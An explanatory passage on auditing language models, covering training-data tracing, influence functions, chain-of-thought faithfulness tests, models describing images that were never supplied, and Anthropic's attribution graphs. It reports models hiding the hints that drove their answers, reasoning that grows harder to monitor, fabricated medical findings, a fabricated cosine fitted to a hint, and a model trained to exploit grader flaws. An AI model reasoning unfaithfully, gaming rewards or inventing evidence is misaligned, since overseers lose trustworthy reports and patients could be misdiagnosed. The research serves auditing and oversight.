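When nothing in the prompt explains a statement, it may come from the training data, which can be searched for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches trillions of training tokens for the longest word-for-word matches with a model's output. The system uses a sorted index, so search time grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. It then ranks the documents that contain the matches.

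A user can easily check such a match by reading the document. But a match shows only that the words were in the training data. Thousands of documents contain "take with food", and the model's output may not depend on any particular one of them.

A source can also influence an output that does not match its text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points lower on snippets of more than 15 tokens. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so 100% means that the true source always comes first.) Renaming variables breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many other documents.

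Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how an output would change if one document had been missing from training. If training minimises the average loss over *n* documents, removing document *z* changes the parameters by roughly

(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of that document's loss and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the output's log-probability gives the document's estimated effect on the output.

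The estimate can be wrong even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model learns the average of 2, 4 and 12, which is 6. According to the formula, removing the 12 lowers the average by 2, but the actual drop is 3. The estimate is off because the formula calculates the effect of a tiny reduction in the record's weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal. With 1,000 records, the error would be only about 0.1%.

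Language models are harder to handle because their training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and researchers have to simplify *H*, as they do the curvature matrix in the Laplace approximation. The best check is to retrain the model without the document and compare the two models, but this is impractical for large models, so tests use smaller ones. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Park and colleagues introduced the check on summed scores, which ContextCite also uses, to test attributions to training data. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and see whether the summed scores rank the results correctly.

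Repetition causes the same difficulty here as in a prompt. If 10,000 web pages state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a low influence for each page does not mean that the model learned the fact elsewhere. Both methods also require the training data, which most commercial developers don't publish, so an outside auditor can rarely use either.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

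Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. These steps read like an explanation, but they are also generated text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises results from Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that models can use these steps to rationalise answers they derived from superficial cues in the prompt.

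In a common test, the experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers change to B after a hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them. The apparent rate of disclosure is 25%. But a model's answers also vary by chance, and if 20 would have changed to B when the original question was asked again, the hint caused only about 180 changes and the rate is nearer 28%.

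Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length and found that the models often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model would defer to the user's opinion. The two results are compatible, since training a model to reason can make it disclose hints more often without making it do so reliably.

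These failures also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and "yes" again when the question reverses the rivers, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model chose "yes" before constructing its arguments. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

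Experimenters can also edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* recounts how Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model may not need the text to reach it, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing down the correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

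Omissions from the reasoning are often the larger problem for an auditor. *Lie to Me* describes research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors, with large differences between model families. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A chain of thought that openly relies on a professor's opinion is still good evidence of a problem, but failure to mention the professor is weak evidence that the opinion had no effect.

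### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model's written reasoning can cite visual evidence that does not exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories in medicine, science and everyday life. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

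The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of skin, 200 times each without supplying an image. The model named a disease much more often than it reported a normal finding or refused, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanomas. A failed upload could therefore lead to a cancer diagnosis. An operator can prevent that particular mistake with ordinary software that checks that an image has arrived before the model runs.

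It is harder to know whether a model uses an image that it does receive. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing could explain some of this, since a model that normally scores 60% on questions with four options would keep 42% of its accuracy by choosing at random. But the wording of questions can also reveal the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to, and sometimes indistinguishable from, those of models that had seen the X-rays.

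A high score and a convincing description don't show that a model used the image. One test is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, but this can understate how much the model gets from the text. GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when the prompt implied an image was there.

Swapping the image is a better test because it shows whether the answer depends on the image, just as editing an X-ray tests a heat map. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions and replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was right. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers, but not to match the correct ones. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they kept about half of their originally correct answers,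 which were now wrong.

Some of those unchanged answers could be ordinary misreadings. A model that relied only on the image and was right 80% of the time would misread about a fifth of the new X-rays and so keep about a fifth of its answers, well below the half that stayed the same. The swap requires labelled images but no access to the model's internals, so a hospital can run it before buying a system.

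### Tracing the computation inside a model

Anthropic's attribution graphs bypass the written reasoning and follow the model's internal calculations. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the neurons with a larger set of units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The method has four steps:

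1. Train the features to reproduce the output of the neuron layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Putting them in place of the neurons gives a replacement model.
2. For one prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and fix the attention at its original values.
3. Compute each feature's direct effect on each later feature as its activation times the weight of the connection. The effects that enter a feature add up to its input.
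4. Delete the weak connections and group related features by hand.

Before the second step, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, so easy words did not inflate this figure. After the second step, the outputs match exactly by construction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the match holds only for the given input. The replacement may also reach the same output through a different computation, so researchers have to test each graph on the original model.

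In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". These interventions are good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

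In a more general test of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

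Attribution graphs can expose unfaithful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, with a hint that the answer was 4. The chain of thought presented 0.8 as the cosine, but the graph showed that the model had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the hint, the reasoning changed to fit. On an easier problem that used the square root of 64, the model correctly computed 8 regardless of the hint.

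They also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the software that grades language models during training. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features that represented these flaws reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. As in the tests with planted marks on X-rays, the researchers knew there was something to find. They acknowledge that the cosine example also does not simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to suspect.

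Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. At that rate, an auditor with 20 suspicious answers might expect to understand about five, if those answers were no harder to trace than the researchers' prompts. Even a successful attribution graph covers only a small part of the model's computation.

Many of the failures come from holding the attention fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The error terms cause other failures. When a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling, the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so nobody could trace why the model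 refused.

A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, addresses the attention problem by introducing a way to break down attention too. OpenMOSS, another research group, has built replacement models that cover both attention and neurons, and Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting models, offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. Such graphs could eventually help show whether a model's description of an X-ray depends on the X-ray.

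Outsiders can now check circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models with public parameters, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that the approach can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but found hints that different replacement models may break down the same mechanism differently. If so, two auditors using different replacement models could draw different graphs for the same answer, much as two attribution methods can explain the same loan decision differently.

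Reading the graphs also takes skilled people a long time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to automate part of the work by building a small graph for selected sentences of a model's reasoning and looking for discrepancies between the graph and the text. A discrepancy could mean that either the reasoning or the replacement model is unfaithful, and an auditor can determine which only by intervening on the original model.
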